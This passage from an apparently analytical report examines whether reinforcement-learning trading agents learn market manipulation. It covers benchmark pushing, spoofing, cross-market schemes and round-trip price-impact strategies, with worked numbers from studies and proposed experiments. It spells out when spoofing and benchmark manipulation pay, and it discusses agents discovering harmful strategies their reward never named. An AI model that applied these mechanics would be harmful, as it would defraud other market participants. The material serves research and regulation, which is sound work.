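Suppose the benchmark stands at 100,000 after 25 trades, and a seller offers a unit for 98,000 that is worth 100,000 to the manipulator. A manipulator following the programmed rule accepts, because its bid is far above the offer. It gains 2,000 on the purchase, but the trade lowers the average by about 77 points. With a ψ of 40, that costs it about 3,077 if the run ends there. A manipulator that took account of the benchmark would decline the offer, unless it expected another trader to accept it and lower the average anyway.

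Every trade has the same weight in this VWAP, whether it takes place at step 10 or step 9,990. The one advantage of trading late is that the manipulator knows by then how many other trades there have been. With a position of 40 units, a costly purchase has a good chance of paying for itself if there have been 20 trades, but probably not if there have been 60.

These openings follow from the rules of the market, and a well-trained agent should find at least some of them. A higher total surplus would not be enough to show that Shearer and Rauterberg's agent found any.

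### Manipulating or just trading better?

Reinforcement learning can beat zero-intelligence traders even when there is no benchmark to manipulate. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman studied simulated markets of the same general kind. They first found equilibria among a small set of zero-intelligence strategies, then had a learning agent search a much larger range for more profitable ones, which it found. So if a learning agent with a benchmark-linked position earns more than a programmed manipulator, some or all of the difference could come from better ordinary trading.

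The cleaner test is to train the same kind of agent three times in the same market, with ψ set to 40, −40 and zero. The agent with no outside position provides a baseline for skilful honest trading. If the first agent pushes the average price above that baseline and the second pushes it below, the outside position must be the cause, because the effect of general trading skill would not change direction with the sign of ψ.

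Shearer and Rauterberg's finding that the manipulator's market surplus falls is better evidence of manipulation than a rise in its total surplus would be, because a trader that had only become more skilful would make more money in the market. But the result depends on which honest trader serves as the comparison. Suppose a programmed honest trader earns 3,000 in the market, a learning agent with no position earns 4,000, and a learning agent with a ψ of 40 earns 3,400. The last agent gave up 600 to move the benchmark, since it would have earned 4,000 with no position. Comparing it with the programmed trader would miss this loss, because it still earns 400 more than that trader.

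Shearer and colleagues had less of a problem with the baseline because their honest and manipulating traders followed the same rule apart from the offset. A learning agent gets its skill from training, so the honest agent it is compared with needs training too.

### Does it count as manipulation without intent?

If the three-way test comes out as expected, the agent trades at prices that make sense only because of its position elsewhere. That is manipulation if judged by its effects. But Wellman told the Senate committee that many of the rules depend on intent to manipulate, and that it is unclear how they would apply to an algorithm that learned manipulation on its own. He called this an example of an "AI loophole", a gap in the law that exists because lawmakers assumed that people make the decisions.

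Joe Hall, a partner at a US law firm, raises the same difficulty in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026). He argues that the doctrine of manipulation has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market. He thinks agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own over many steps, threatens this assumption "in a particularly direct way".

Such an intention would be hard to find inside a DDPG agent. The critic estimates the total reward for each possible price. If it estimates 520 for a high bid and 500 for a low one, the extra 20 might come from the benchmark, a better chance of trading or an error, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between them. The agent may raise its bids because higher bids earn more reward, without any internal record that they do so by moving a benchmark. It also doesn't need to deceive anyone. The background traders who sell to it at a high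 price are not misled, and most of them would willingly sell at that price again.

One reply is that the agent's intentions don't matter much, because a person chose its reward. That reply is strong in this experiment, because the researchers wrote the benchmark payoff into the reward to study manipulation. A firm that did the same would resemble a manager who sends an employee to buy cattle, pays her a bonus on the firm's cattle futures and says nothing about how to trade. Most people would hold the manager partly responsible for the result.

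Wellman's testimony distinguishes two dangers: people who deliberately use AI to manipulate, and profit-seeking algorithms that end up manipulating although nobody specified it. The experiment barely fits the second, because the agent was explicitly rewarded for a higher benchmark, though not told to manipulate. The University of Michigan's *Senate testimony* (2023), a news article about the hearing, describes the research as showing a possible mismatch between what a developer specifies and what an AI does. The mismatch here is fairly narrow, since the reward specified the agent's goal and left only the method unspecified.

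The reply is weaker when nobody has deliberately written a benchmark into the reward. A firm might use one agent to trade both cattle and cattle futures, and reward it for the change in the value of the firm's account. Because the futures pay according to the index, the reward depends on the benchmark even though no benchmark appears in the code. With ten contracts, the account gains $5,000 whenever the index rises by one cent. The developer may never have considered how this would affect the agent's cattle purchases.

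Whether that developer is to blame depends partly on what they could have foreseen. Before anyone had run such experiments, a developer might have said that the agent's conduct surprised them. That excuse is less convincing now that researchers have reported the result and the small-distortion argument gives a general reason to expect it. But a law that requires intent may still not cover a developer who was only careless. According to the University of Michigan, Wellman concludes that lawmakers need to find ways to define intent for AI systems.

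A law that looked only at trades and ignored their purpose could instead catch honest firms. Cornerstone Research's *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims* points out that heavy trading while a benchmark is being set often looks identical to routine risk management, such as a pension fund concentrating its trades at the close or an airline hedging its fuel costs. Cornerstone is a litigation consultancy, so it has a professional interest in such distinctions, but its examples are ordinary.

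Fix orders in the currency market are an especially awkward case. *Banging the Close*, a paper on heavy trading around the time a benchmark is set, describes them as orders in which an investor asks a dealer to trade at a benchmark price that nobody knows yet. Suppose a dealer promises to sell a client 200 units at the VWAP. The dealer receives more if the VWAP rises, so it has a benchmark-linked position of 200 units. It also has an innocent reason to buy, since it needs 200 units to deliver.

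Suppose the dealer buys 190 units beforehand at 100, then buys the last ten at 105 during the benchmark window, while others make 100 trades at 100. As in the first worked example, the VWAP comes to about 100.45. The client pays about 20,091 for units that cost the dealer 20,050, so the dealer makes about 41 at the client's expense. The dealer had to deliver all 200 units it bought. An investigator who saw only the ten purchases could not tell whether the dealer paid 105 to raise the benchmark or because it was running out of time.

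An investigator would look for messages or testimony from a human dealer, but a trained agent can also be run again under different conditions. The University of Michigan quotes Wellman as saying that simulations resembling real financial systems could help regulators understand an algorithm before a firm releases it. An investigator could put the agent in such a simulation, set its outside position to zero and see whether it still pays 105.

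That test is simple only if the agent observes the size of its position. If the position stayed the same throughout training, the agent's policy may have no input for it, in which case the agent will keep bidding 105 however the investigator changes ψ. The investigator would then have to train a second agent without the position, using the firm's own training program and a realistic market. Trading firms guard these details closely, as Wellman told the senators, so a regulator would probably need legal powers to get them.

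## Do learning agents spoof, and has any done so for a position in another market?

Learning agents have also spoofed in simulated markets, but they profited in the same market they distorted. There appears to be no published experiment in which an agent learned to spoof, or to trade at a loss, in one market to benefit a position it traded in another.

### Which traders a spoofer can fool

Wang and Wellman put two kinds of background trader in their market. The zero-intelligence traders ignore the order book. The others use heuristic belief learning, which means they estimate from recent orders how likely a bid at each price is to succeed. For a bid at price *P*, the estimate is *A* / (*A* + *R*). *A* counts the accepted bids at or below *P* and the offers to sell at or below *P*, which are evidence that *P* is high enough. *R* counts the rejected bids at or above *P*, which are evidence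 that it is too low. The trader then picks the price with the highest expected gain.

Suppose a buyer values a unit at 105 and is choosing between bids of 100 and 102. For a bid of 100, *A* is 6 and *R* is 2, so the estimated chance of a trade is 0.75 and the expected gain is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. For 102, the counts are 9 and 1, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the buyer bids 100. A spoofer then leaves an order to buy 200 units at 101, and nobody sells to it. After about 200 steps, the buyer counts those units as rejected bids. The estimated chance for 100 drops to 6/208 and the expected gain to about 0.14. The estimate for 102 doesn't change because the spoof order was at a lower price, so the buyer now bids 102.

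The programmed spoofer's 200-unit order is huge for a market where everyone else trades single units and, in the smaller version, about 12 units wait on each side of the book. Wang and Wellman ran 20,000 pairs of markets that differed only in whether the spoofer was present. The spoofer raised prices wherever there were belief-learning traders and had no effect in markets made up entirely of zero-intelligence traders. The belief-learning traders lost more than the zero-intelligence traders gained, so the background traders as a group were worse off with the spoofer, which was not the case in the benchmark simulation.

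Wang and Wellman found that the spoofer gained little from spoofing. They tested a trader that buys below the security's mean value, waits 1,000 steps and sells above it, with and without a spoof order during the wait.

| Background traders | Average profit without spoofing | Average profit with spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 201.8 | 206.1 |
| 65 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

In the smaller market, spoofing added about 2% to a profit the trader would have made anyway. An agent learning from profit alone would have to detect that difference in very noisy results.

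The opportunity to spoof persisted in most of the markets, though, even when Wang and Wellman let the background traders change strategy in response to the spoofer. Fewer traders used belief learning, but some still did because reading the order book remained worthwhile despite the false orders, and the spoofer could still mislead them.

### Learning when to spoof, or at what price

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues model a trader who holds two futures contracts in a rising market and wants to reach a target level of growth. They reduce the problem to a small grid in which each cell is a different portfolio and each purchase or sale moves the trader one cell. An obstacle marks a trade that fails because nobody will take the other side, and a manipulative purchase moves the obstacle out of the way.

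In the baseline, a manipulative trade cost the same as an honest one. From the cell beside the obstacle, the trader could reach the target in two moves by spoofing or four by trading honestly, so it spoofed. Spoofing was also among the best actions in most other cells, often tied with an honest one. When the researchers raised the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, only honest actions remained optimal. Making the spoof unreliable was less effective. Some manipulative actions were still optimal even when the spoof moved the obstacle only 10% of the time, but nearly all of them went in the same direction as the honest choice under fines, where the trader could find a counterparty whether or not the spoof worked.

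This is weak evidence that an agent would discover spoofing. The researchers solved the model by value iteration, which calculates the best action in each cell from a complete set of rules, so the trader didn't have to learn by trial and error what a spoof does. They also chose a grid on which manipulation could be optimal, and acknowledge that it might not be on other grids.

The spoofer in Gu, Wang and colleagues' *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (2024) always places an order to buy 200 units just below the best bid, together with a genuine order to sell one unit. Through trial and error, it learns only what price to ask for that unit, from 1 to 200 above its estimate of the final value. It was trained over 2,500 simulated runs with proximal policy optimisation, another reinforcement-learning method.

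The market also contains a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. The researchers varied how many offers it makes close to the estimated value to create nine markets, ranging from very liquid, where large trades barely move the price, to illiquid. The learned policy earned much more than a spoofer that always asked 1 above the estimate, especially in illiquid markets. But so did a spoofer that always asked the best fixed amount above the estimate, which the researchers found for each market by testing every tenth value. That amount was 10 in the most liquid market and 140 in the least liquid.

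Liquidity limits spoofing here in two ways. The market maker's cheap offers add to *A* in the belief formula, so belief-learning traders see that modest bids can succeed. Those offers also undercut the spoofer's own, so buyers take them first. The spoofer's genuine order can also offset the effect of its false one. When it asked only 1 above the estimate, its cheap unsold offers pulled the market price down, despite its false order to buy 200 units.

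As in Wang and Wellman's test, part of the profit in Gu and colleagues' experiment must be the ordinary gain from selling units for more than they turn out to be worth. A comparison with the same agent selling without the false order would separate that gain from the profit the false order adds.

### Spoofing with ordinary orders

Cartea (2020) presented a model at Oxford in which false buy orders were an explicit part of the strategy. In the later model by Cartea and colleagues, the agent is a market maker that chooses among seven ordinary actions at each step. It can place a one-unit limit order to buy or sell at the best price, place a large limit order to buy or sell, buy or sell one unit by market order, or do nothing. Unfilled limit orders expire before the next step.

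The agent's state consists of its inventory *q*, which is the number of units it owns (or owes, if *q* is negative), and whether the order book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. A book is buy-heavy if the tilt described in the first section is above one third, which means more than twice as many units are waiting at the best bid as at the best ask.

The reward at each step is

change in wealth − α*q*²

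where α (alpha) measures how much the market maker dislikes holding inventory. With an α of 0.01, it pays a penalty of 0.01 per step for one unit, 0.04 for two and 0.09 for three, so it normally tries to get back to zero. It makes its money from the spread, the gap between the best ask and the best bid. A limit order that trades earns half the spread, because it buys below the midpoint or sells above it. A market order loses half the spread.

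The two-step spoof described in the first section can be profitable because other traders react with a delay. When the agent places a large buy order, the book is buy-heavy at the next step, even though the order is gone by then. A sell order placed at that step is more likely to trade. The researchers assume at first that a large order always tilts the book this way, and that at most one unit of it trades.

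### What the Nasdaq data show

Cartea and colleagues used Nasdaq data for April 2023, covering Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla, to estimate how traders respond to the tilt of the order book. Market orders to buy Apple shares arrived 0.060 times per second when the book was sell-heavy, 0.176 times when it was neutral and 0.525 times when it was buy-heavy.

They then placed imaginary one-share orders at the back of the queue in the recorded data and checked whether each would have traded. For Apple, the chances of trading within five seconds were:

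| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Buy | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

A calculation with these figures shows where the profit comes from. Suppose the market maker owns two Apple shares and looks two steps ahead. The book is sell-heavy and stays that way unless a large order changes it.

| First order | Second order | Expected number of trades |
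|---|---|---|
| Sell one | Sell one | 0.44 + 0.44 = 0.88 |
| Buy one | Sell one | 0.62 + 0.44 = 1.06 |
| Large buy | Sell one | 0.62 + 0.58 = 1.20 |

Each trade earns half the spread. Buying one share and then selling one is ordinary market making, in which the market maker buys from the many people who want to sell and sells later. A large first order adds another 0.14 trades, because the book then has more buy orders than sell orders when the second order arrives.

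The disadvantage of the large buy order is that, if it trades, the market maker owns three shares when it wanted none. Over the two steps, the expected penalties total about 4.4α for selling twice and 11.7α for the large buy followed by a sale. The second plan earns an extra 0.32 half-spreads but adds 7.3α in penalties, so it is better if α is below about 4% of the half-spread. In the full model the agent looks ahead indefinitely, so the threshold is different, but the trade-off is the same.

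### When the best policy includes spoofing

Cartea and colleagues prove that for some range of α the best policy spoofs, provided that orders trade in the pattern seen in the Apple table. Sell orders must do better the more buy-heavy the book is, and buy orders the reverse. In addition:

- in a buy-heavy book, a sell order must be more likely to trade than a buy order (0.58 against 0.47 for Apple);
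- in a sell-heavy book, a buy order must be more likely to trade than a sell order (0.62 against 0.44).

All six stocks met these two conditions, whether the agent acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a market that failed them might still reward spoofing. They also don't give the value of α at which spoofing starts. A firm that disliked inventory enough could trade all six stocks with an algorithm that never spoofs.

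For a market maker with shares to sell, the best action changes in a fixed order as α rises from zero: buy one, place a large buy order, place a large sell order, sell one, and finally sell by market order. At low values the agent will hold more shares if that helps it earn the spread, while at high values it sells immediately. Spoofing happens in between, when the agent tolerates the risk that its large buy order will trade but wants to sell at the next step. Some of these actions may not be best at any value of α.

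A narrower spread makes spoofing less attractive. In the two-step example, the benefit is a fraction of the spread, while the inventory penalty doesn't depend on the spread. Halving the spread therefore halves the highest α at which spoofing is worthwhile. In the full model, the upper limit on α also shrinks in proportion to the spread. Spoofing disappears as the spread approaches zero, because with no spread the market maker can sell by market order at no cost and has no reason to manipulate.

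### Two reasons to spoof, and one that may not count

Spoofing can help this market maker reduce its inventory or earn the spread. If its main goal is to reduce inventory, the large buy order makes its later sale more likely, and it is better off if the large order doesn't fill. If its main goal is to earn the spread, it also benefits when the large order fills, because it can then complete a profitable round trip by selling quickly into the tilted book.

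Cartea and colleagues checked which motive applied to a market maker that held two shares in a sell-heavy book and acted every five seconds. For Amazon, whenever spoofing was optimal, the market maker was better off if the large order traded. For Cisco, this was true at lower values of α, but at higher values the market maker was better off if the order did not trade.

US commodities law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution, so a trader who hopes the order will trade is not spoofing. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) therefore changed their terms in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, calling the whole pattern quote-based manipulation and reserving "spoofing" for cases where the agent prefers the large order not to trade. By that stricter definition, the Amazon agent manipulates the market but does not spoof.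 García Arenas (2025) keeps the distinction in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, and finds that manipulation can still arise when the asset's value has a trend, when the agent can quote at several prices and when more than one unit of a large order can trade.

### How far to trust the Nasdaq test

The test assumes that a book tilted by a false order behaves like one tilted by genuine orders, which is open to doubt. Good news about a company brings in both waiting buy orders and immediate purchases, so some of the 0.525 purchases per second would have happened however the book looked. A false order tilts the book without the news that prompts those purchases.

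Another problem is that the measured chances probably overstate what a false order would achieve, because they include the effect of short sell queues. A book can be buy-heavy because many people are waiting to buy or because few are waiting to sell. When few are waiting to sell, a new sell order trades sooner because it has fewer orders ahead of it. A spoofer can make the book buy-heavy by adding a large buy order, but that doesn't shorten the queue of sellers.

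Cartea and colleagues state that, after allowing for order size, more buying still takes place in buy-heavy books. Multiplying their arrival rates by their average order sizes supports this for Apple, where purchases rise from about 9 shares per second in a sell-heavy book to about 33 in a buy-heavy one. But purchases fall from about 70 to 21 for Tesla and from about 21 to 10 for Microsoft. Sell orders in those two stocks are still more likely to trade when the book is buy-heavy, which a short queue of sellers would explain but a rush of buyers would not.

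Traders do seem to watch the tilt. Cartea and colleagues cite a survey by the Dutch financial regulator that found it to be one of the key inputs to trading firms' algorithms. They also relaxed the assumption that a large order always works. For most of the stocks, their conditions still held when such orders failed in up to 20% to 50% of cases, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, the limit was between 4% and 20%, depending on how often the agent acted.

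The size of the order needed also varies widely between stocks. On average, 583 Apple shares were waiting at the best bid and 600 at the best ask. Making that book buy-heavy would take a buy order for a little over 600 shares. The same calculation gives about 125 shares for Microsoft and 3,700 for Intel. In the model, a larger order adds no cost and at most one unit of it can trade, so the model leaves out the risk of suddenly owning thousands of Intel shares.

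### Would a real learner find it?

Cartea and colleagues assume that the algorithm reaches the best policy. They defend this by noting that common methods have proofs of convergence, including Q-learning, a form of the lookup-table method described in the last section. Those proofs require the agent to try every action in every state again and again, in a market whose rules stay the same. This model is small enough for an agent to do that in a simulation, but a trading firm could not practically run that many experiments in a real market. Neural networks also have no such guarantee.

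Their paper does include a learning program, in an experiment with two market makers. But both agents started from a policy that the researchers had already solved for and that included spoofing. In one version, each agent started with four Amazon shares and acted every half-second. The two agents averaged 16.2 and 18.3 spoofing sequences per 50 steps with the solved policies, and 1.2 and 15.2 after Q-learning.

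Cartea and colleagues interpret this as coordination, in which one agent learns to exploit the tilt that the other creates, so that their large orders don't cancel each other out. The experiment shows that learning agents can adapt their spoofing to each other, but not that they can discover spoofing themselves. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) provides more direct evidence of discovery, as its profit-maximising agent found spoofing by itself before Byrd trained it to stop.

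| Study | What the researchers supplied | What the agent had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wellman | The whole strategy | Nothing |
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Spoofing as a single action | When to use it |
| Gu and colleagues | The false order | The price of the genuine order |
| Cartea and colleagues | Ordinary orders, and a solved policy to start from | How to adapt to another spoofer |
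| Byrd | Ordinary orders and cancellations | The sequence |

### Has any agent done this across two markets?

None of these agents had a position in a second market that its spoofing could affect. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues' trader holds two contracts, but nothing in the model links their prices. The agent in Shearer and Rauterberg's benchmark experiment has a linked position, but it is a fixed payoff that the agent cannot buy or sell. Zhang's theoretical model connects a derivative contract to the market that determines its payment, but he derives the traders' best strategies himself instead of having agents learn them.

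Cartea and colleagues note that the same share often trades on several exchanges, so the false order and the genuine one can be in different order books. Gu and colleagues cite research that found cross-market spoofing viable between some pairs of currency markets. Neither point comes from an agent that learned to spoof across markets.

Of the linked markets that would suit an experiment, the simplest is the same share traded on two exchanges. The experiment could extend Cartea and colleagues' model so that the chance of trading on one exchange depends on the tilt of both exchanges' order books. The agent could then place a large buy order on the first exchange and sell on the second.

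An index future and a fund that holds the index's shares are more loosely connected. Traders called arbitrageurs keep the two prices together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. An agent that owned units of the fund could place large buy orders for the index future, wait for the fund's price to follow, and then sell its units. It would have to learn how long the fund's price takes to follow.

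Options are harder to learn from, because their payoff does not rise steadily with the share price. A call option with a strike price of 100 pays the amount by which the share price exceeds 100 at expiry, and nothing if the price is lower. If the share is certain to end near 95, pushing it up to 96 costs money and does not increase the payoff, so the last section's argument that a small distortion is almost always profitable fails. An agent would find the strategy easily only if the price was already near or above the strike.

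In electricity markets, the first step would usually be a losing trade instead of a spoof. A financial transmission right pays its holder the difference between the day-ahead prices at two places on the grid. Suppose electricity costs $40 per megawatt-hour at both places, so that a right covering 100 megawatt-hours pays nothing. The holder buys 20 megawatt-hours at the second place, which raises the day-ahead price there to $42, and sells them back the next day at $40. The holder loses $40 on the electricity and receives $200 on the right. An equilibrium model can show that such a trade is profitable, but it assumes the trader already knows that. Power markets have a large modelling literature, so it is less certain than in finance that no study has tested whether agents learn to do this.

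### Why a second traded market is harder than a benchmark

Unlike the benchmark agent, an agent that trades in a second market has to buy its position and later sell it, and its own trades move the price against it both times.

Let each unit bought raise the price by *k*₁ in the first market and *k*₂ in the second, and let a fraction *h* of any rise in the first market carry over to the second. The agent holds *N* units in the second market and buys *x* units in the first. On average it overpays by *k*₁*x*/2 per unit, so it loses *k*₁*x*²/2. Its holding in the second market gains *Nhk*₁*x*. The best number to buy is *x* = *Nh*, which leaves a profit of

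*k*₁*h*²*N*² / 2

If the agent also has to build up the position and then sell it, each stage costs it *k*₂*N*²/2. The whole scheme is profitable only if

*k*₁*h*² > 2*k*₂

For example, let *N* be 100, *h* be 0.5 and both *k*₁ and *k*₂ be 0.02. The agent buys 50 units in the first market and makes 25 from the manipulation, but buying and selling the 100 units in the second market costs it 200. With *h* at 0.5, the agent would profit only if the first market's price moved more than eight times as easily as the second's. Manipulation is therefore most dangerous when a much deeper market follows the price of a thin one.

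A trader that already owns the 100 units and has to sell them anyway pays the cost of selling whether or not it manipulates, so the 25 is all extra profit. Spoofing also makes manipulation more profitable, because a false order that nobody accepts avoids the loss in the first market, though the trader still pays the cost of trading in the second.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

Researchers could build the experiment largely from existing parts. It needs two limit order books for claims on the same fundamental value, each with its own background traders. Programmed arbitrageurs would link the prices, and some belief-learning traders would read both books. Before adding the learning agent, the researchers could push up the price in the first market and measure how much of the rise reached the second. If almost none did, the agent's failure to learn manipulation would be very weak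 evidence that learning agents don't manipulate linked markets.

The agent could place and cancel ordinary orders in both markets and observe both order books and its own holdings. Its reward would be the cash it made across both markets plus the final fundamental value of anything it still held. Valuing those holdings at the market price would be a mistake, because the agent could then earn reward by pushing up the price of units it never sold, and the experiment would be testing a flaw in the reward calculation.

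The main comparison is with an agent that trains in the same linked markets but cannot trade in the second. Two more versions would help identify the cause.

| Position in second market | Are the prices linked? | What a manipulator would do in the first market |
|---|---|---|
| Owns 100 units | Yes | Overpay, or place false buy orders |
| Owes 100 units | Yes | Sell too cheaply, or place false sell orders |
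| None, and cannot trade there | Yes | Neither, on account of the second market |
| Owns 100 units | No | Neither, on account of the second market |

An agent might still spoof in the first market for the profit available there, as Byrd's did, so the comparison has to measure how its behaviour changes with the position and the link, not just whether it spoofs.

The direction of the agent's trades would also help distinguish manipulation from hedging. A hedger who owns 100 units in the second market would sell in the first to lose less if both prices fell, whereas a manipulator with the same holding would buy. The agent in the benchmark experiment had no reward for reducing risk, but a two-market agent with an inventory penalty like Cartea and colleagues' would have one, which would give it a reason to sell when manipulation required buying.

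A harder version would start the agent with no holdings, so it would have to learn to build the second position as well as find the trades that make it profitable. The formula above predicts roughly when this would be worthwhile, so the researchers could gradually deepen the second market and check whether the agent starts to manipulate at about the point where *k*₁*h*² exceeds 2*k*₂.

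## How readily do agents find manipulation when they hold no outside position?

A trader with no benchmark-linked position and no second market can profit from moving a price only by buying before the price rises and selling before it falls back, for a gain that exceeds the cost of moving it. In many markets, no pattern of trades achieves this. The experiments below mostly use markets where some pattern does, because large trades move the price proportionally less than small ones, other traders follow trends, or another trader believes social media posts.

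### A market where a round trip can pay

The market that Tsaknaki and colleagues built has no order book and no other traders, only a formula for the price. A run lasts 21 steps, and the agent starts and ends with no holding. At each step it buys *v* units, or sells if *v* is negative, and its trade has two effects:

- The agent pays *kv* more per unit than the current price, where *k* is 0.0003. This is temporary impact, which disappears by the next step.
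- The price then rises by θ (theta) times the tenth root of *v*, where θ is 0.0001, and stays there. This is permanent impact. A sale lowers the price by the same rule.

A random shock also moves the price at every step.

The tenth root is what makes manipulation possible. Suppose instead that the permanent effect were proportional to the trade, so that buying *v* units raised the price by θ*v*. Each trade would change the price of every later one, and before temporary costs the expected profit would be −θ times the sum of the products of all pairs of trades. Because the trades in a round trip add up to zero, that sum equals minus half the sum of their squares. The expected profit would therefore be

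(θ/2 − *k*) × (*v*₁² + *v*₂² + … + *v*₂₁²)

With these numbers the first bracket is −0.00025, so every round trip loses money, whatever its pattern.

If price impact grows with the tenth root of trade size, a trade ten times as large moves the price only 1.26 times as far. A trader can therefore raise the price with many small purchases, then sell everything in a few large trades that lower it much less.

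### Twenty small purchases and one sale

Suppose the agent buys 0.07 units at each of the first 20 steps and sells all 1.4 units at the last step. Each purchase raises the price by about 0.000077, so the 20 purchases together raise it by about 0.00153. The agent pays an average of 0.00075 above the starting price, because its early purchases are cheaper. Temporary impact lowers the sale price by 0.00042, so the agent sells at 0.00111 above the starting price. It gains 0.00036 per unit, or about 0.0005 in total. The sale also lowers the price permanently, but only after the agent has been paid.

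Tsaknaki and colleagues derive a formula for all plans of this kind, in which the agent buys *a* units at each of *n* steps and sells at an even pace over the rest. The expected profit is

*Aa*¹·¹ − *Ba*²

where

*A* = (*n*θ/2) × [(*n* + 1) − (20 − *n*) × (*n* / (21 − *n*))⁰·¹]

*B* = *k* × [*n* + *n*² / (21 − *n*)]

The first term is the gain from the rising price and the second is the temporary cost. For 20 purchases and one sale, *A* is 0.021 and *B* is 0.126, and the best *a* is about 0.070. The same calculation for other plans gives:

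| Steps spent buying | Steps spent selling | Best purchase per step | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.00051 |
| 19 | 2 | 0.134 | 0.00088 |
| 18 | 3 | 0.184 | 0.00104 |
| 17 | 4 | 0.218 | 0.00104 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.038 | 0.00001 |

Buying and selling at nearly the same speed earns almost nothing, because the sales undo what the purchases did. Selling everything in one step is also wasteful, because the temporary cost of that sale is about 0.0006, more than the plan's whole profit. Spreading the sale over three steps therefore doubles the profit.

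### What the trained agent earned

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a DDPG agent on 500 runs and tested the trained policy on 1,000 new ones. The agent observed only the step number, its holding and the price. By the end of training, it bought throughout the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last step.

They compared it with the best plan of the kind in the table above and with a numerical optimiser that could set a different amount at every step. Both used the market's exact rules. Two other versions of the optimiser first estimated the rules, one from 500 simulated orders and the other from 5,000. The results below are average profits in units of 0.0001. The *p*-value is the probability of an average at least that far from zero if the true profit were zero.

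| Method | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 11 (*p* = 0.40) | 5 (*p* = 0.01) | 5 (*p* = 0.001) |
| Best two-speed plan | 32 (*p* = 0.48) | 14 (*p* = 0.07) | 13 (*p* = 0.01) |
| Optimiser, rules known | 48 (*p* = 0.58) | 25 (*p* = 0.11) | 23 (*p* = 0.02) |
| Optimiser, 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Optimiser, 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |

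Volatility here is the standard deviation of the random shock at each step. At the two lower levels, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit of about 0.0005. This is close to the 0.00051 that the formula gives for 20 purchases and one sale, and about half the expected profit of the best two-speed plan. At the highest level, no method made a significant profit, including the two that were given the rules.

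The agent may still have learned to manipulate in that last case. Volatility does not appear in the formula for expected profit, so a given plan earns the same on average however noisy the market is. The standard deviations of the agent's results were 0.0434, 0.0077 and 0.0051, almost exactly in proportion to volatility, which suggests that it learned nearly the same plan each time. If the agent bought the same amount at every step, those figures imply about 0.048 units a step at all three levels, which should earn about 0.00045. At the highest volatility, that profit is 1% of the standard deviation, and distinguishing it from luck would take roughly 37,000 test runs rather than 1,000.

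The highest volatility level may also be too high. Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on the volatility of Microsoft shares over 0.39 days, the typical duration of a large order, but applied it to each of the 21 steps. Spreading it over the whole run would give about 0.0037 per step, much closer to the value in the middle column.

The optimiser loses heavily because it has to estimate the rules, and if it underestimates its costs, it will trade far too much. In the 20-and-1 plan, buying a tenth of the best amount still earns about 0.00008, while buying ten times the best amount loses about 0.048, nearly a hundred times the profit available. Part of the agent's advantage is therefore that it traded in small amounts. The comparison also isn't quite equal, even with 500 runs each, because the agent could experiment with its own trades, while the optimiser had to learn from orders that somebody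 else had executed at a steady pace.

### How much of this did the agent discover?

The agent found a profitable strategy without being told the rules of the market. But the published reward would have led it to buy even if buying had no effect on the price.

A trader who buys *v* units at a price of *S* pays *Sv*, plus *kv*² in temporary costs. The reward that Tsaknaki and colleagues state for each step is

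*Sv* − *kv*²

which credits the agent with the price of what it buys when it should charge for it. They point out themselves that the trade with the highest immediate reward is *S*/2*k*, which is always a purchase. The last step then forces the agent to sell. An agent that wanted only to buy, and knew nothing of price impact, would produce the same sequence of 20 purchases and one sale.

They also trained the agent with the sign of the first term reversed, so that the reward was −*Sv* − *kv*², which matches the real cash flow. The agent then sold first. Selling first is just as profitable as buying first, because the market is symmetrical and a trader can push the price down and buy back cheaply. But the agent had another reason to sell first, because it discounted later rewards by 1% a step. If the price stays at 1, selling a unit at the first step brings in 1, and buying it back at the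 last step seems to cost only 0.82. This apparent gain of 0.18 per unit doesn't depend on moving the price, and it is far larger than anything manipulation could earn here.

The stated reward does not explain the size of the agent's trades. At a price of 1, the formula *S*/2*k* gives 1,667, far above the limit of 15 units a step, so an agent following that reward should have bought as much as it could. At 15 units a step, it would have lost about 28 per run. The 20-and-1 plan is profitable only below 0.137 units a step, less than 1% of the allowed range, and the trained agent's trades ended up within that profitable range. Either the agent learned something real about costs or the program's reward differed from the published one.

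A cleaner experiment would reward the agent only for its final cash and train a second agent in the market with proportional impact, where every round trip loses money. An agent that had learned to exploit price impact should stop trading there. If it still bought for 20 steps, its reward would be the more likely explanation for the buying.

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of agent on hourly cryptocurrency prices and called one of them a manipulator. It receives a bonus each time it changes its position, meant as a stand-in for wash trading (trading with oneself to create false activity) and for trading ahead of others' orders. The agent changes its position often, but this follows directly from the reward. It could not manipulate the market, because it can only be out of the market, half invested or fully invested,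 and its trades never affect the price, as Aldridge and colleagues acknowledge. They report that the manipulator had the fewest stressful periods but also the longest. These are periods of loss for the agent's own strategy and don't measure harm to a market.

### Trading against people who follow trends

Other traders can also make a round trip profitable if they respond to price changes. Suppose a manipulator buys ten units at an average of 101, pushing the price from 100 to 102. If nobody reacts, selling the ten units pushes the price back to 100. The average sale price is also 101, so the manipulator makes nothing. If trend-followers push the price on to 105 before the manipulator sells, the same sale lowers it to 103. The manipulator then receives 104 on average and earns 30, as in a pump-and-dump scheme but without the usual false claims.

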